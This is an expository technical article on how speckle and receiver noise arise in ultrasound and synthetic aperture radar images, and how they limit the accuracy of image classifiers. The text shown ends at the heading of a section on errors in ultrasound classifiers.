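# Speckle and Sensor Noise as Causes of Error in Machine-Learning Classifiers for Ultrasound and Radar Images

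## How ultrasound and radar make images and how classifiers read them

Medical ultrasound and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite, both build images from the echoes of pulses they send out. Speckle is the grainy pattern that appears when echoes from many scatterers, too close together for the instrument to separate, reinforce or cancel one another. Sensor noise is random signal from the receiving equipment, present even when no echo returns. Both can cause errors in classifiers, the programs that sort images into classes. The trade article *Image Noise Reveals Weaknesses in Breast Ultrasound AI* summarises a 2026 experiment by Arriz-Jorquiera, Bakht, Uysal and colleagues. A neural network called Inception V3 classified clean breast-ultrasound images with about 91% accuracy, but it labelled more of the cancers benign as the researchers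 added noise.

Such a task is diagnostic in the broad sense that the software must determine what something is from its echoes. It may have to classify a breast lump as benign or malignant, distinguish sea ice from open water, or identify a vehicle in a field. In each case, the echo changes considerably before it reaches the software.

### One ultrasound pulse, from probe to screen

An ultrasound probe holds an array of small elements, usually piezoelectric ceramics, which vibrate when a voltage drives them and produce a voltage when a returning wave presses on them. Clinical probes mostly work between 2 and 18 megahertz, according to *Skeletal Muscle Assessment Using Quantitative Ultrasound*. Higher frequencies give a finer image but do not reach as deep, as *A Decade of Progress in Ultrasound Assessments of Subcutaneous and Total Body Fat* explains. Luijten, Chennakeshava and colleagues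 (2022), in *Ultrasound Signal Processing*, put the smallest measurable structure at about half a wavelength. At 5 megahertz in soft tissue that is 0.15 millimetres, but the real limit is coarser because the pulse is several wavelengths long. The resolution cell is the smallest patch of tissue, or of ground for radar, that the instrument can separate from its neighbours.

The elements fire with slightly different delays, so that their waves arrive together at a chosen depth. Part of the pulse turns back wherever the acoustic impedance of the tissue changes, impedance being density times the speed of sound. At a flat boundary between impedances $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, met head-on, the reflected share of the intensity is

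$$\left(\frac{Z_2 - Z_1}{Z_2 + Z_1}\right)^2.$$

Air has such a low impedance that even a thin layer reflects nearly all the sound, so sonographers put gel on the skin. Inside an organ, most of the echo comes from many small irregularities that each scatter a little sound back.

Every element records the returning pressure tens of millions of times a second. Turning these recordings into an image is the job of beamforming, and the commonest method, delay-and-sum, is simple enough to write down. For a pixel at position $\mathbf{r}$, a pulse that starts from $\mathbf{r}_e$ and an element at $\mathbf{r}_c$, the travel time out and back is

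$$\tau_c = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{r}_e - \mathbf{r} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{r}_c - \mathbf{r} \rVert}{v},$$

where $v$ is the speed of sound. The scanner reads each element's recording at its own $\tau_c$ and takes a weighted average over all the elements. Echoes that really came from $\mathbf{r}$ line up and reinforce one another. Echoes from elsewhere are out of step and partly cancel, and so does noise that differs from element to element.

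The least certain quantity is $v$, the speed of sound. *Open-H-RF* (Stevens, Penninga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public collection of raw ultrasound recordings, states that scanners usually assume 1,540 metres per second everywhere. The true speed ranges from about 1,450 in fat to above 1,600 in muscle, so a point 30 millimetres down in pure fat would appear almost 2 millimetres too deep. In real tissue, where speeds are mixed, the echoes also don't line up properly, which blurs the image.

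The beamformed signal still oscillates at the frequency of the pulse. Envelope detection keeps the height of that oscillation and discards its phase, which is its position within the cycle. The Hilbert transform produces a copy of the signal shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and the envelope is the square root of the sum of the squares of the original and the copy. Deep echoes are weak because tissue absorbs sound, so the scanner also multiplies the signal by a factor that grows with depth. This step is called time gain compensation, and *Assessment of Early Breast Cancer Response to Chemotherapy with Ultrasound Radiomics* places it before envelope detection. The operator can also adjust the overall gain. Gain amplifies sensor noise along with the echoes, so noise tends to be most visible in the deep part of an image, where the echoes are weakest.

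The envelope's range of values is far too wide for a screen to display. Logarithmic compression makes the grey level proportional to the logarithm of the envelope, so each doubling of echo strength adds the same amount of brightness. This makes both faint structures and faint noise visible. Scan conversion then maps the samples from the fan of scan lines onto a rectangular grid of pixels. The result is the B-mode image, the ordinary grey-scale ultrasound picture. *Reinforcement Learning for Ultrasound Image Analysis* (2025) observes that most machine-learning applications start from this finished image. By then, on Stevens and colleagues' estimate, the data have shrunk by roughly two orders of magnitude, and neither the phase nor the separate signals from the transducer elements can be recovered.

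Commercial scanners process the image further. Their makers use different beamforming, compression, speckle reduction and later filtering, and don't disclose the details, as *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) notes for heart ultrasound. *Does Vendor Image Processing Matter?* (Stenhede and Ranjbar, 2026) measured the effect of this processing for one General Electric heart scanner by comparing its native data with the displayed image. After scan conversion alone, the two differed by 33.8 grey levels on average. The best possible brightness curve cut the difference to 5.4, and a small neural network that could also alter local texture cut it to 3.1. Most of the maker's processing therefore adjusts brightness, but the rest includes changes to fine texture, which is where speckle appears.

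### One SAR image, from pulse to pixel

A radar beam spreads with distance, so an antenna small enough to fly could not by itself distinguish neighbouring vehicles. SAR produces a sharper image by sending pulses and receiving their echoes from successive points along the flight path, then combining the echoes in phase, as Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAIPAS*. These points serve the same purpose as the array of elements in an ultrasound probe.

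Each radar pulse is a chirp, a burst of constant strength whose frequency rises or falls steadily. *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022) describes how the ground's shape, roughness and electrical properties affect the amplitude and phase of the echo. *Synthetic aperture imaging with intensity-only data* (2019) restates the usual rule that the resolution cell shrinks along the line of sight as the chirp covers a wider band of frequencies, and across the line of sight as the radar's path gets longer.

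The survey for *ATRNet-STAR*, a set of vehicle images by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), illustrates these rules. A drone flew at 10 metres per second and sent about 125 pulses a second, one for every 8 centimetres of flight. Its chirps had a bandwidth of 1,200 megahertz. The speed of light divided by twice that bandwidth is 12.5 centimetres, which agrees with the resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres that Liu and colleagues report. Satellite positioning and motion sensors tracked the drone, because an uncorrected wobble would misalign the echoes.

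Software then focuses the echoes, which means that it undoes the chirp and aligns the contributions of each patch of ground. Every pixel that comes out is a complex number,

$$z = I + iQ = A\,e^{i\varphi},$$

with an in-phase part $I$ and a quadrature part $Q$ (a quarter of a cycle apart), or equivalently an amplitude $A$ and a phase $\varphi$. One can think of it as two images, a real and an imaginary one, as *Optical images-based edge detection in Synthetic Aperture Radar images* (2015) suggests. Detection drops the phase and keeps either the amplitude $A$ or the intensity $A^2$. The choice matters more than it seems to, since an echo with ten times the amplitude has a hundred times the intensity, and a noise level quoted for one kind of image means something else on the other.

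Many SAR products also average several looks, independent measurements of the same scene, to reduce speckle. The averaging has to come after detection, because averaging complex values would only produce another interference pattern, as grainy as the first. *SynSAR* (2026) presents a SAR simulator that adds echoes as complex numbers, applies detection, and then averages the looks. Using several looks lowers the resolution, because each look uses only part of the available data. Finally, the image is placed on a map grid and often converted to a more compact number format. Liu and colleagues offer both the complex data and an 8-bit amplitude image produced by non-linear scaling. As input to a classifier, the 8-bit image is much like any grey-scale photograph.

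### What "coherent" means

It is not a photograph, though. *Total Variation Restoration of Speckled Images Using a Split-Bregman Algorithm* (2009) groups SAR, ultrasound and laser imaging together as coherent systems. In a coherent system the echoes from one resolution cell add as waves, phase included, before anything measures their strength. Take two equal scatterers in the same cell, each of which alone would give an intensity of 1. Together they give

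$$|1 + e^{i\varphi}|^2 = 2 + 2\cos\varphi,$$

which is anything between 0 and 4, depending on the phase difference $\varphi$. Moving one scatterer a quarter of a wavelength further away lengthens its round trip by half a wavelength, enough to turn a 4 into a 0. That distance is about 0.08 millimetres for ultrasound at 5 megahertz and 8 millimetres for a radar at 9.6 gigahertz.

A camera would give about 2 in every case. Daylight mixes many wavelengths with unrelated phases, so the interference averages out during the exposure and the intensities add. A coherent image of perfectly uniform ground or tissue is therefore uneven, while a photograph of the same surface is smooth. *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling* (2020) compares a SAR image with an optical image of the same scene. The SAR image is much noisier, with a salt-and-pepper look in areas that should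 look uniform.

### What a classifier does with the picture

A learned classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters that takes in an image's pixel values and gives a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, often convolutional ones, which slide small filters across the image and pass the results through further layers of filters. The network learns these filters from images with known labels. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a penalty, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For an image of a cancer, the penalty is about 0.1 if the network gives the malignant class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. The penalty doesn't distinguish the outline of a tumour from the speckle around it, so training will use either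 one if it helps to separate the classes in the training images.

Three public datasets recur in the research:

- BUSI, which Al-Dhabyani, Gomaa and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dataset of breast ultrasound images*, holds 780 normal, benign and malignant breast images from 600 women at a Cairo hospital.
- MSTAR is a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that United States defence agencies released in the 1990s, and on its standard test deep networks now score about 99%.
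- ATRNet-STAR covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

Two of the published totals need correcting. Al-Dhabyani and colleagues report 487 benign images in BUSI, which would bring the dataset to 830 images, but Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023) count 437 in *Letter to the Editor*. Shaya (2026) notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that the 194,324 images of ATRNet-STAR include each picture twice, in two coordinate systems. The version Shaya used has 97,375 images.

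Researchers divide such a dataset into training, validation and test sets. They fit the network's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to make decisions such as when to stop training or which version to keep. The test set should stay untouched until the end, because every choice based on it slightly inflates the final score. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images*, Tupper and Gagné (2025) split most of their ultrasound datasets 7:1:2 and, where patient identifiers existed, kept all of a patient's images in the same set. Stenhede and Ranjbar also split by patient, and they scored their test set once, after freezing every model.

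Pawłowska and colleagues found that 155 of the BUSI images are copies or near-copies of others in the set, so a random split can put the same tumour in both training and test. ATRNet-STAR has a similar problem because its standard 40-class split is random and, according to Shaya, images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates. Overlap between training and test images probably accounts for part of the high scores on both datasets.

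Accuracy, the most common score, is the share of test images that get the right label. Recall belongs to a single class. Malignant recall is the share of truly malignant cases that the classifier labels malignant, and the malignant cases it misses are its false negatives. The two scores can move in opposite directions, as in these invented counts for 100 tumours, 30 of them malignant:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
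|---|---|---|
| Malignant, labelled malignant | 24 | 18 |
| Malignant, labelled benign (false negatives) | 6 | 12 |
| Benign, labelled benign | 50 | 66 |
| Benign, labelled malignant (false positives) | 20 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 84% |
| Malignant recall | 80% | 60% |

Classifier B is ten percentage points more accurate but misses twice as many cancers. It classifies 16 more benign tumours correctly but 6 fewer malignant ones, and accuracy gives every tumour equal weight. BUSI has 437 images of benign tumours and 210 of malignant ones, so a program that labelled all of these images benign would be 68% accurate and find no cancer.

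Some networks draw outlines instead of choosing a class, and for these the usual measure is the Dice score. If $P$ is the predicted region and $T$ the correct one, it is

$$\frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|},$$

which is 0 when the two do not touch and 1 when they coincide. Two regions of 100 pixels each that share 80 score 0.8.

All of these scores describe a classifier's performance on one test set, and they may not hold when the data in use differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift. Stenhede and Ranjbar showed this by training networks to outline parts of the heart on images with and without their imitation of the General Electric filtering. When training and test images had the same treatment, mean Dice scores differed by at most 0.3 points out of 100. When only the test images were filtered, the score on their hospital's scans fell by 4.3 points for the main pumping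 chamber and by 11.4 for its muscular wall. Part of the difference may be because the wall is a thin band, so a misplaced edge affects a larger share of it. On CAMUS, a second public set of heart scans, the same change lowered the score by less than one point, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data.

In a more severe example from radar, Shaya trained a network on ATRNet-STAR images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. It recognised 96.8% of held-out images from those scenes, but 22.8% of images from factories, city streets and woodland. Noise that is present in use but missing from the training images is also a distribution shift. It can occur without a change of hospital or landscape, for example when a lesion lies deeper than usual and returns a weaker echo.

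## How speckle and sensor noise arise and how to tell them apart

The echo from a deep lesion is already speckled when it reaches the probe, and the receiver then adds random sensor noise. Speckle and sensor noise can look much alike on a screen, but they respond differently to averaging pixels, turning up the gain or scanning the same place twice, so it matters which one is degrading an image.

### Speckle as a sum of echoes

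Suppose that a resolution cell holds $N$ scatterers, and that scatterer $k$ returns an echo with amplitude $a_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$. The receiver gets the sum of these echoes,

$$A e^{i\varphi} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k e^{i\varphi_k}.$$

The sum is like a walk across a flat field, where each echo is a step of length $a_k$ in the direction $\varphi_k$, and the amplitude $A$ is the straight-line distance from start to finish. If the steps happen to point roughly the same way, the walk ends far from its start and the pixel is bright. The same number of scatterers can produce a dark pixel if the steps double back on one another, because the walk then ends near its start.

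Argenti, Lapini and colleagues (2013), in *A Tutorial on Speckle Reduction in Synthetic Aperture Radar Images*, make two assumptions about this sum: no single echo is much stronger than the rest, and the phases are independent and spread evenly over the whole cycle. The assumption about phase is reasonable because a cell is usually several wavelengths across, while a shift of a quarter of a wavelength is enough to reverse an echo. Squaring the amplitude gives the intensity,

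$$I = A^2 = \sum_k a_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} a_j a_k \cos(\varphi_j - \varphi_k).$$

Over many cells the cosines average to zero, so the mean intensity is $\mu = \sum a_k^2$. Most users want this mean because it measures how strongly the tissue or ground reflects. In any one cell, however, the cosines do not cancel, and the remainder is speckle.

With many scatterers the central limit theorem applies. The in-phase and quadrature parts of the sum become independent Gaussian variables, each with mean zero and variance $\mu/2$. The intensity exceeds some value $t$ when the walk ends outside a circle of radius $\sqrt{t}$, and the chance of that is

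$$P(I > t) = \int_{\sqrt{t}}^{\infty} \frac{2r}{\mu}\, e^{-r^2/\mu}\, dr = e^{-t/\mu}.$$

So the intensity follows an exponential distribution, and the amplitude follows the Rayleigh distribution, which is the function under the integral. Engineers describe speckle with these distributions as "fully developed."

An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean. In a uniform field, 63% of the pixels are darker than the true mean. Goldfinger (1982) considered this noise particularly troublesome because its standard deviation is so large. If the field reflects twice as strongly, the mean and the standard deviation both double. One can therefore write $I = \mu u$, where $u$ is an exponential variable with mean 1 whatever the field. This is why Lee (1985), in *Speckle Suppression and Analysis for Synthetic Aperture Radar Images*, describes speckle as basically multiplicative.

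An easy check is to plot the standard deviation against the mean for a number of patches that look uniform. Multiplicative noise gives a straight line through the origin, with a slope equal to the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean), while noise of constant strength gives a flat line.

For one look, the relative spread of the intensity is 100%. If the same image is stored as amplitude, the relative spread is 52%, because the mean of a Rayleigh variable is always 1.91 times its standard deviation. This ratio is a useful test for fully developed speckle. Tuthill, Sperry and Parker (1988), in *Deviations from Rayleigh Statistics in Ultrasonic Speckle*, used it to find how many scatterers the theory needs. They simulated a 2.5-megahertz pulse passing through about 5 centimetres of tissue and varied the number of scatterers per pulse width. The ratio was 1.47 at two scatterers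 per pulse width and stayed within 0.1 of 1.9 from five upwards. The review *Basic concept and clinical applications of quantitative ultrasound (QUS) technologies* gives ten or more scatterers per resolution cell as the condition for speckle. The two numbers do not really conflict, because Tuthill and colleagues counted scatterers along a single line and the review counts them within a whole cell.

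One strong reflector breaks the assumptions. If it contributes a steady intensity $S$ on top of speckle of mean $\mu$, the amplitude follows what statisticians call a Rice distribution, and the relative spread of the intensity falls to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mu^2 + 2S\mu}}{S + \mu}.$$

The standard deviation of the intensity is 42% of its mean when $S$ is ten times $\mu$, and 14% when $S$ is a hundred times $\mu$. A metal corner on a vehicle therefore keeps about the same brightness in a radar image, while the grass around it varies widely.

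### Two regions, and how many pixels it takes to separate them

Averaging $L$ independent looks leaves the mean at $\mu$ and cuts the variance to $\mu^2/L$, so the relative spread falls to $1/\sqrt{L}$, which is 50% for four looks and 25% for sixteen. For radar, Argenti and colleagues report that averaging also worsens spatial resolution by a factor of $L$. In ultrasound, an operator can get extra values by compounding, or scanning the same spot from several directions. Burckhardt (1978) calculated in *Speckle in ultrasound B-mode scans* that scanners that kept only the brightest value at each point would benefit almost as much as those that averaged. In both cases, the benefit depends on how many of the values are independent.

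In a simple example, a program has to decide from the intensity $I$ of one pixel whether it came from a dark patch of ground or tissue, with mean intensity 1, or an equally common bright patch, with mean intensity 2. The probability densities are $e^{-I}$ for the dark patch and $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-I/2}$ for the bright one, and the best possible rule picks the patch with the higher density. The densities are equal at $I = 2\ln 2$, or about 1.39, so the program should answer "bright" above that value and "dark" below it. A pixel from the dark patch exceeds 1.39 a quarter of the time, and a pixel from the bright patch falls below it half the time, so the average error is 37.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

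With several independent pixels the program compares their average with the same threshold. The average follows a gamma distribution, which gives these errors:

| Independent pixels | Dark patch called bright | Bright patch called dark | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 30.2% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 7.2% | 9.8% | 8.5% |

At 64 pixels the average error is about 0.3%. No classifier that has only these pixel values can beat the figures in the table, however many images it trained on, because the rule already uses the exact probabilities. A classifier could do better only by using other information, such as the shape of the patch or its surroundings.

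Using information theory, Arsenault and April (1985) found in *Information Content Of Images Degraded By Speckle Noise* that an image with fully developed speckle can convey at most about 0.2 bits per speckle. At that rate, answering a yes-or-no question takes at least five speckles, and more when the two answers differ as little as they do here.

The word "independent" matters a great deal in practice, because neighbouring pixels seldom are. Every instrument turns a single point scatterer into a small blur, its point spread function. Two pixels closer together than the width of that blur contain echoes from many of the same scatterers, so they tend to be bright or dark together. If the blur has a Gaussian profile, $e^{-x^2/2s^2}$, then the intensities of two pixels a distance $d$ apart have the correlation

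$$e^{-d^2/2s^2}.$$

This is 0.61 at a distance of $s$, 0.14 at $2s$ and 0.01 at $3s$. A speckle grain is therefore about as large as the point spread function. In ultrasound, the beam widens away from its focus and the grain widens with it, which is why *Blind Source Parameters for Performance Evaluation of Despeckling Filters* treats speckle statistics as dependent on depth. Scan conversion then interpolates between samples, which further correlates neighbouring pixels.

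If each speckle grain covers a block of 2 by 2 pixels, a 4 by 4 patch holds roughly four independent values rather than sixteen. The error on the two patches is then closer to 25% than 8.5%. A small lesion can span hundreds of pixels on the screen but give only a few dozen independent measurements of its brightness.

### What logarithmic compression does

Taking the logarithm turns the product $I = \mu u$ into a sum, $\log I = \log \mu + \log u$, in which the speckle term no longer depends on how bright the region is. Hoekman (1991) showed in *Speckle ensemble statistics of logarithmically scaled data* that the standard deviation of this term is constant. For one look, it is $\pi/\sqrt{6}$ in natural logarithms, or 5.6 decibels (ten decibels being a tenfold change in intensity). The two patches in the example differ by only 3 decibels. On a display that spreads 60 decibels over 256 grey levels,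 the patches differ by about 13 levels, while the speckle within each patch has a standard deviation of about 24 levels.

Taking the logarithm makes speckle additive, but the result isn't the symmetric, zero-mean noise that textbooks usually assume. Xie, Pierce and Ulaby (2002), in *Statistical properties of logarithmically transformed speckle*, warn that the logarithm totally changes the statistics of a SAR image. The distribution becomes skewed towards dark values. One pixel in a hundred lies at least 20 decibels below the mean intensity, whereas the brightest hundredth starts only 6.6 decibels above it, so compressed speckle looks like a grey surface full of small dark holes. The average of the logarithms is also 2.5 decibels lower than the logarithm of the average, so averaging after compression gives a darker result than averaging before it.

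Compression can also hide the usual signs of speckle. In a clinical liver scan, Tuthill and colleagues found that the ratio of mean to standard deviation was 2.71 in the compressed image, far above the theoretical value of 1.91. After they undid the compression, the ratio was 1.53. They attributed this lower-than-expected value to a few strong reflectors in the region.

This may also explain why the level of speckle seems to vary so much in practice even though theory fixes it. *Noise-Aware Boundary-Enhanced Generative Learning for Ultrasound Speckle Reduction* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this level as varying with the scanner's settings, the depth and the tissue. In raw single-look data from uniform tissue, the relative spread is always the same, but a finished image has usually gone through compounding, filtering and an adjustable compression curve, each of which changes how grainy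 it looks.

### Sensor noise and the test of repetition

Sensor noise comes mostly from the random motion of electrons in the receiver and its first amplifier. The most direct way to measure it is to record with the transmitter switched off.

The noise adds to the echo before detection. If $s$ is the echo and $n$ the noise, both complex numbers, the image shows

$$|s + n|^2 = |s|^2 + |n|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Re}(s n^*).$$

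Sensor noise is strictly additive only in the raw signal. In the image, it raises the average by the mean noise intensity, $\nu$, and the last term also makes the fluctuation larger where the echo is strong. Adding random numbers to the pixels of a finished B-mode image therefore imitates sensor noise only loosely. It imitates speckle even more loosely if each pixel's number is drawn independently, because real speckle comes in grains.

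Speckle and sensor noise are hard to separate in a single image. Over a uniform region the echo and the noise are both complex Gaussian variables, so their sum is too, and its intensity is again exponential, with mean $\mu + \nu$. An image of pure receiver noise therefore has the same form of distribution as an image of speckled grass. The texture can also match, because the noise goes through some of the same filters as the echo. In the radar model that Argenti and colleagues set out, the noise enters before the step that compresses the chirp. When Tuthill and colleagues added 10% noise to their simulated ultrasound signals, none of their statistics changed significantly. Gu and colleagues estimate the noise level of a scan by subtracting from each point the average of its six neighbours and measuring how widely the results vary. A method like this responds to rapid variation of any origin,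 so it cannot tell how much comes from the tissue and how much from the receiver.

Repeated imaging separates speckle from sensor noise. If the scene and the instrument's position and settings stay the same, the scatterers return the same phases and the speckle pattern repeats, while the sensor noise changes each time. In *Speckle2Self*, Li, Navab and Jiang (2025) stress that repeated ultrasound scans under identical settings give nearly identical images. They point out that a well-known method of training noise-removal networks therefore fails on ordinary scanners, because it needs two images of the same scene with independent noise.

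Subtracting one such image from another removes the speckle and leaves only the effect of the noise. For a region of fully developed speckle, the correlation between the two intensity images is

$$\left(\frac{\mu}{\mu + \nu}\right)^2.$$

The correlation is 0.83 where the echo is ten times as strong as the noise. It drops to 0.25 where the two are equal and to zero where there is no echo. A map of the correlation across an image would show which areas still depend on the patient or the ground and which are mostly receiver noise.

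The requirement that nothing change between scans is strict, because breathing alone moves organs by much more than a quarter of a wavelength. When tissue moves as a block, the speckle at first moves with it and changes only gradually, but it changes quickly if the scatterers move relative to one another. *A Novel Reconstruction Method of K-Distributed Sea Clutter with Spatial–Temporal Correlation* reports radar measurements of the sea in which the speckle loses its correlation within 10 milliseconds, while the broader pattern of brightness lasts much longer. Speckle may therefore differ between two scans only because something moved. The test works best on a fixed laboratory target or on frames taken in very quick succession.

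Sensor noise can add to the error that speckle causes. If the receiver adds noise with a mean intensity of 1 to both patches in the earlier example, their means become 2 and 3, and the error from 16 independent pixels rises from 8.5% to 21%. Subtracting the known noise level from every pixel restores the original means but doesn't reduce the error, because it shifts both distributions by the same amount. Averaging ten repeated recordings before detection would cut the noise intensity to a tenth and bring the error most of the way back to 8.5%, but never below it, because each recording contains the same speckle.

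### Where the noise is worst, and the artefacts that resemble it

The more the tissue attenuates sound, the more time gain compensation amplifies the noise in the deep part of an ultrasound image. Tuthill and colleagues give the attenuation of liver at 2.5 megahertz as 0.125 nepers per centimetre, or about 1.1 decibels per centimetre each way. An echo from a depth of 10 centimetres therefore returns about 150 times weaker in intensity than the same echo from near the skin, and compensating for the loss multiplies the noise at that depth by the same factor. Attenuation rises roughly in proportion to frequency, so using 5 megahertz to get a finer image would increase the factor to over 20,000.

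Roscoe, Dee and Zwiggelaar, in *Coping with Noise in Ultrasound Images*, call ultrasound notorious for its low signal-to-noise ratio. The receiver is not the only cause. Some of the worst disturbances are real echoes that took an indirect path, or regions that the sound never reached.

Haze is common in heart scans. It appears when sound bounces around among the ribs, fat and muscle of the chest wall, or arrives from outside the main beam, and the scanner draws these late echoes at depths where nothing produced them. Reverberation also puts echoes at the wrong depth, but in a regular pattern. When sound travels back and forth between the probe and a strong reflector at depth $d$, later echoes arrive after two and three round trips, and the scanner places copies of the reflector at $2d$ and $3d$.

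A shadow forms behind anything that reflects or absorbs most of the sound, such as a gallstone, a rib or a pocket of gas. *Acoustic shadow detection* (Hu, 2019) describes two ways for software to find shadows. Geometric methods follow the path of the beam and need details of the probe, such as its focal length and curvature, while other methods use only the grey levels. Radiologists rely on shadows as evidence, so software that removed every shadow as a defect would discard useful information. For example, many breast cancers cast a shadow because their fibrous tissue absorbs sound, while a fluid-filled cyst absorbs little and leaves a bright strip behind it.

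Radar images have a noise floor, the brightness that the receiver's own noise gives to a pixel. Engineers usually express it as the reflectivity at which the ground would return an echo as strong as the noise. Calm water, smooth tarmac and the radar shadows behind buildings send back very little, so receiver noise can make up much or all of the image there. Argenti and colleagues write that this noise is always negligible beside speckle in SAR images, and they contrast SAR with ultrasound on this point. "Always" seems too strong, because their own derivation drops the noise term only for sufficiently high signal-to-noise ratios. The noise floor also varies across an image. The antenna illuminates some parts of the scene less strongly than others, and the processor brightens those parts to compensate, which also brightens their noise. In images from the Sentinel-1 satellites, this produces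 visible bands.

Other transmitters add radio interference when they share the radar's frequencies. Their signals weaken less on the way to the receiver because they travel only one way, while a radar pulse has to travel out and back. Focusing compresses the radar's own chirps into points but smears signals of any other shape over many pixels.

These disturbances leave different marks on an image and behave differently in a second one:

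| Disturbance | Visible sign | In a repeat from the same position |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic noise in ultrasound | Grain that flickers and grows stronger with depth | New grain every time |
| Haze | Grey veil over areas that should be black, such as the heart's chambers | Mostly stays put, even while the heart moves beneath it |
| Reverberation | Evenly spaced bright bands, each fainter than the one above | Stays, but moves if the operator presses harder |
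| Acoustic shadow | Dark strip running away from the probe | Stays, but swings round if the probe tilts |
| Radar noise floor | Grain of the same average brightness on any dark surface | Same average, new grain |
| Radio interference | Bright streaks or patches that ignore coastlines and field edges | Comes and goes with the other transmitter |

Like speckle, haze, reverberation and shadow repeat from frame to frame in a still scene, so averaging frames does not remove them. Changing the angle helps with all of them because it changes the paths the sound takes.

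### Whether speckle is noise at all

If speckle repeats exactly, it is debatable whether it should be called noise. Li and colleagues say it isn't noise in the conventional sense, though they use the word for convenience. Argenti and colleagues acknowledge that speckle has "an information content, even if difficult to exploit". Their example is a pair of radar images of the same scene. The similarity of the two speckle patterns indicates how well the echoes have kept their phase relationship, and measuring ground movement from radar phase depends on that relationship.

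The clearest uses of speckle involve motion. The pattern travels with the tissue over short distances, so software can follow a small block of grains from frame to frame and measure how a heart wall stretches, even where the wall has no edges or landmarks. When somebody sweeps a probe across the skin, the pattern changes gradually, because the beam has a certain thickness and successive images share part of their speckle. This change can be used to measure the probe's movement without a separate position sensor. *Speckle Detection in Ultrasound Images Using First Order Statistics* (Prager, Gee and colleagues, 2001) mentions that researchers estimate the spacing of neighbouring scans from the loss of correlation between them. For the Gaussian blur described earlier, a correlation of 0.61 between two images means that the probe has moved by a distance $s$.

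Getting information about the tissue itself is harder. Tuthill and colleagues observe that in fully developed speckle, only the average brightness depends on the tissue, while the grain size depends on the instrument. The review of quantitative ultrasound goes further, stating that the pattern has no correlation with the structure of the scatterers, but Li and colleagues call speckle highly tissue-dependent. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the position of every scatterer affects the pattern, so different tissue gives a different pattern. But countless arrangements of scatterers would give patterns with the same statistics, and nobody can work out the arrangement from the image.

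The statistics become more informative when scatterers are few. Suppose that they are equally strong and fall at random, with an average of $M$ in each cell. Some cells then hold more of them than others, and this adds to the fluctuation from interference. The variance of the intensity, divided by the square of its mean, becomes

$$1 + \frac{1}{M}.$$

With an average of two scatterers per resolution cell, the variance of the intensity divided by its squared mean is 1.5, so measuring this spread also gives an estimate of scatterer density. The effect shrinks quickly as density rises. At ten scatterers per cell the value is 1.1, and telling that from the 1.0 of fully developed speckle with reasonable confidence takes around 1,600 independent cells, more than a small lesion contains.

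Two families of distributions describe such departures. The K distribution starts from the idea that the mean intensity is itself uneven, as it is over forest or a rough sea, and gives it a gamma distribution with shape parameter $\kappa$. For $L$ looks, the relative variance of the intensity is then

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{L}\right)\left(1 + \frac{1}{\kappa}\right) - 1.$$

When $\kappa$ is large, the distribution approaches that of ordinary speckle. With $\kappa = 2$ and one look, the relative variance is 2, twice that of ordinary speckle. It stays above 0.5 however many looks are averaged, because averaging reduces the interference but not the real variation in the scene. Argenti and colleagues report that the K distribution fits observed intensities well, provided the scene varies on a coarser scale than the speckle.

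The Nakagami distribution makes no claim about the cause. *Biomedical Application of Photoacoustics* gives it for the amplitude as

$$p(A) = \frac{2 m^m A^{2m-1}}{\Gamma(m)\,\Omega^m}\, e^{-mA^2/\Omega},$$

where $\Omega$ is the mean intensity and $m$ sets the shape. The value of $m$ is one divided by the relative variance of the intensity. Fully developed speckle has $m = 1$. Sparse or clumped scatterers push it lower, and a steady strong echo pushes it higher. In *Algorithms and Results of Eye Tissues Differentiation Based on RF Ultrasound*, researchers fitted this distribution to raw echoes from a 15-megahertz probe in order to tell the tissues of the eye apart.

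It is unclear how much such numbers reveal. *The first order statistics of backscatter from the fractal* reviews decades of attempts to estimate quantities such as the number of scatterers per unit volume by fitting different distributions to echoes from liver and other soft tissue. Earlier, Tuthill and colleagues had added strong, evenly spaced reflectors to their random scatterers. When the spacing was a whole number of wavelengths, the echoes reinforced one another and the ratio of mean to standard deviation rose to 4.08. When it was an odd number of half-wavelengths, the echoes cancelled and the ratio returned to 1.85, about the same as without the reflectors. They concluded that this ratio alone is too ambiguous to identify a population of scatterers. In their liver scan, compression alone also moved the ratio from one side of 1.91 to the other, and a classifier that works from B-mode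 images receives only the compressed version.

Speckle can nonetheless be the information a classifier needs. Salem and Diab (2026), in *Structural Preservation Governs Data Augmentation in Deep Learning-Based Laser Speckle Material Classification*, used 39,609 close-up images of 30 materials under laser light, which consist almost entirely of speckle. They trained 120 networks with different random changes to the training images. Networks trained with blurring performed very poorly, with every blurred setting scoring below 0.11 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms and weights all classes equally. Noise drawn separately for each pixel also hurt performance, while noise with its own grain structure was associated with better scores.

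Salem and Diab conclude that blur destroys the fine structure that identifies a material. That is plausible, but if they tested the networks on sharp images, as is usual in such experiments, part of the collapse may come from the mismatch between blurred training images and sharp test images. They also used the same physical samples for training and testing. Finally, a directly photographed laser pattern from a bare surface retains fine detail that an ultrasound scanner's compression and filtering alter before the image reaches a classifier.

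## Errors caused by noise in ultrasound classifiers

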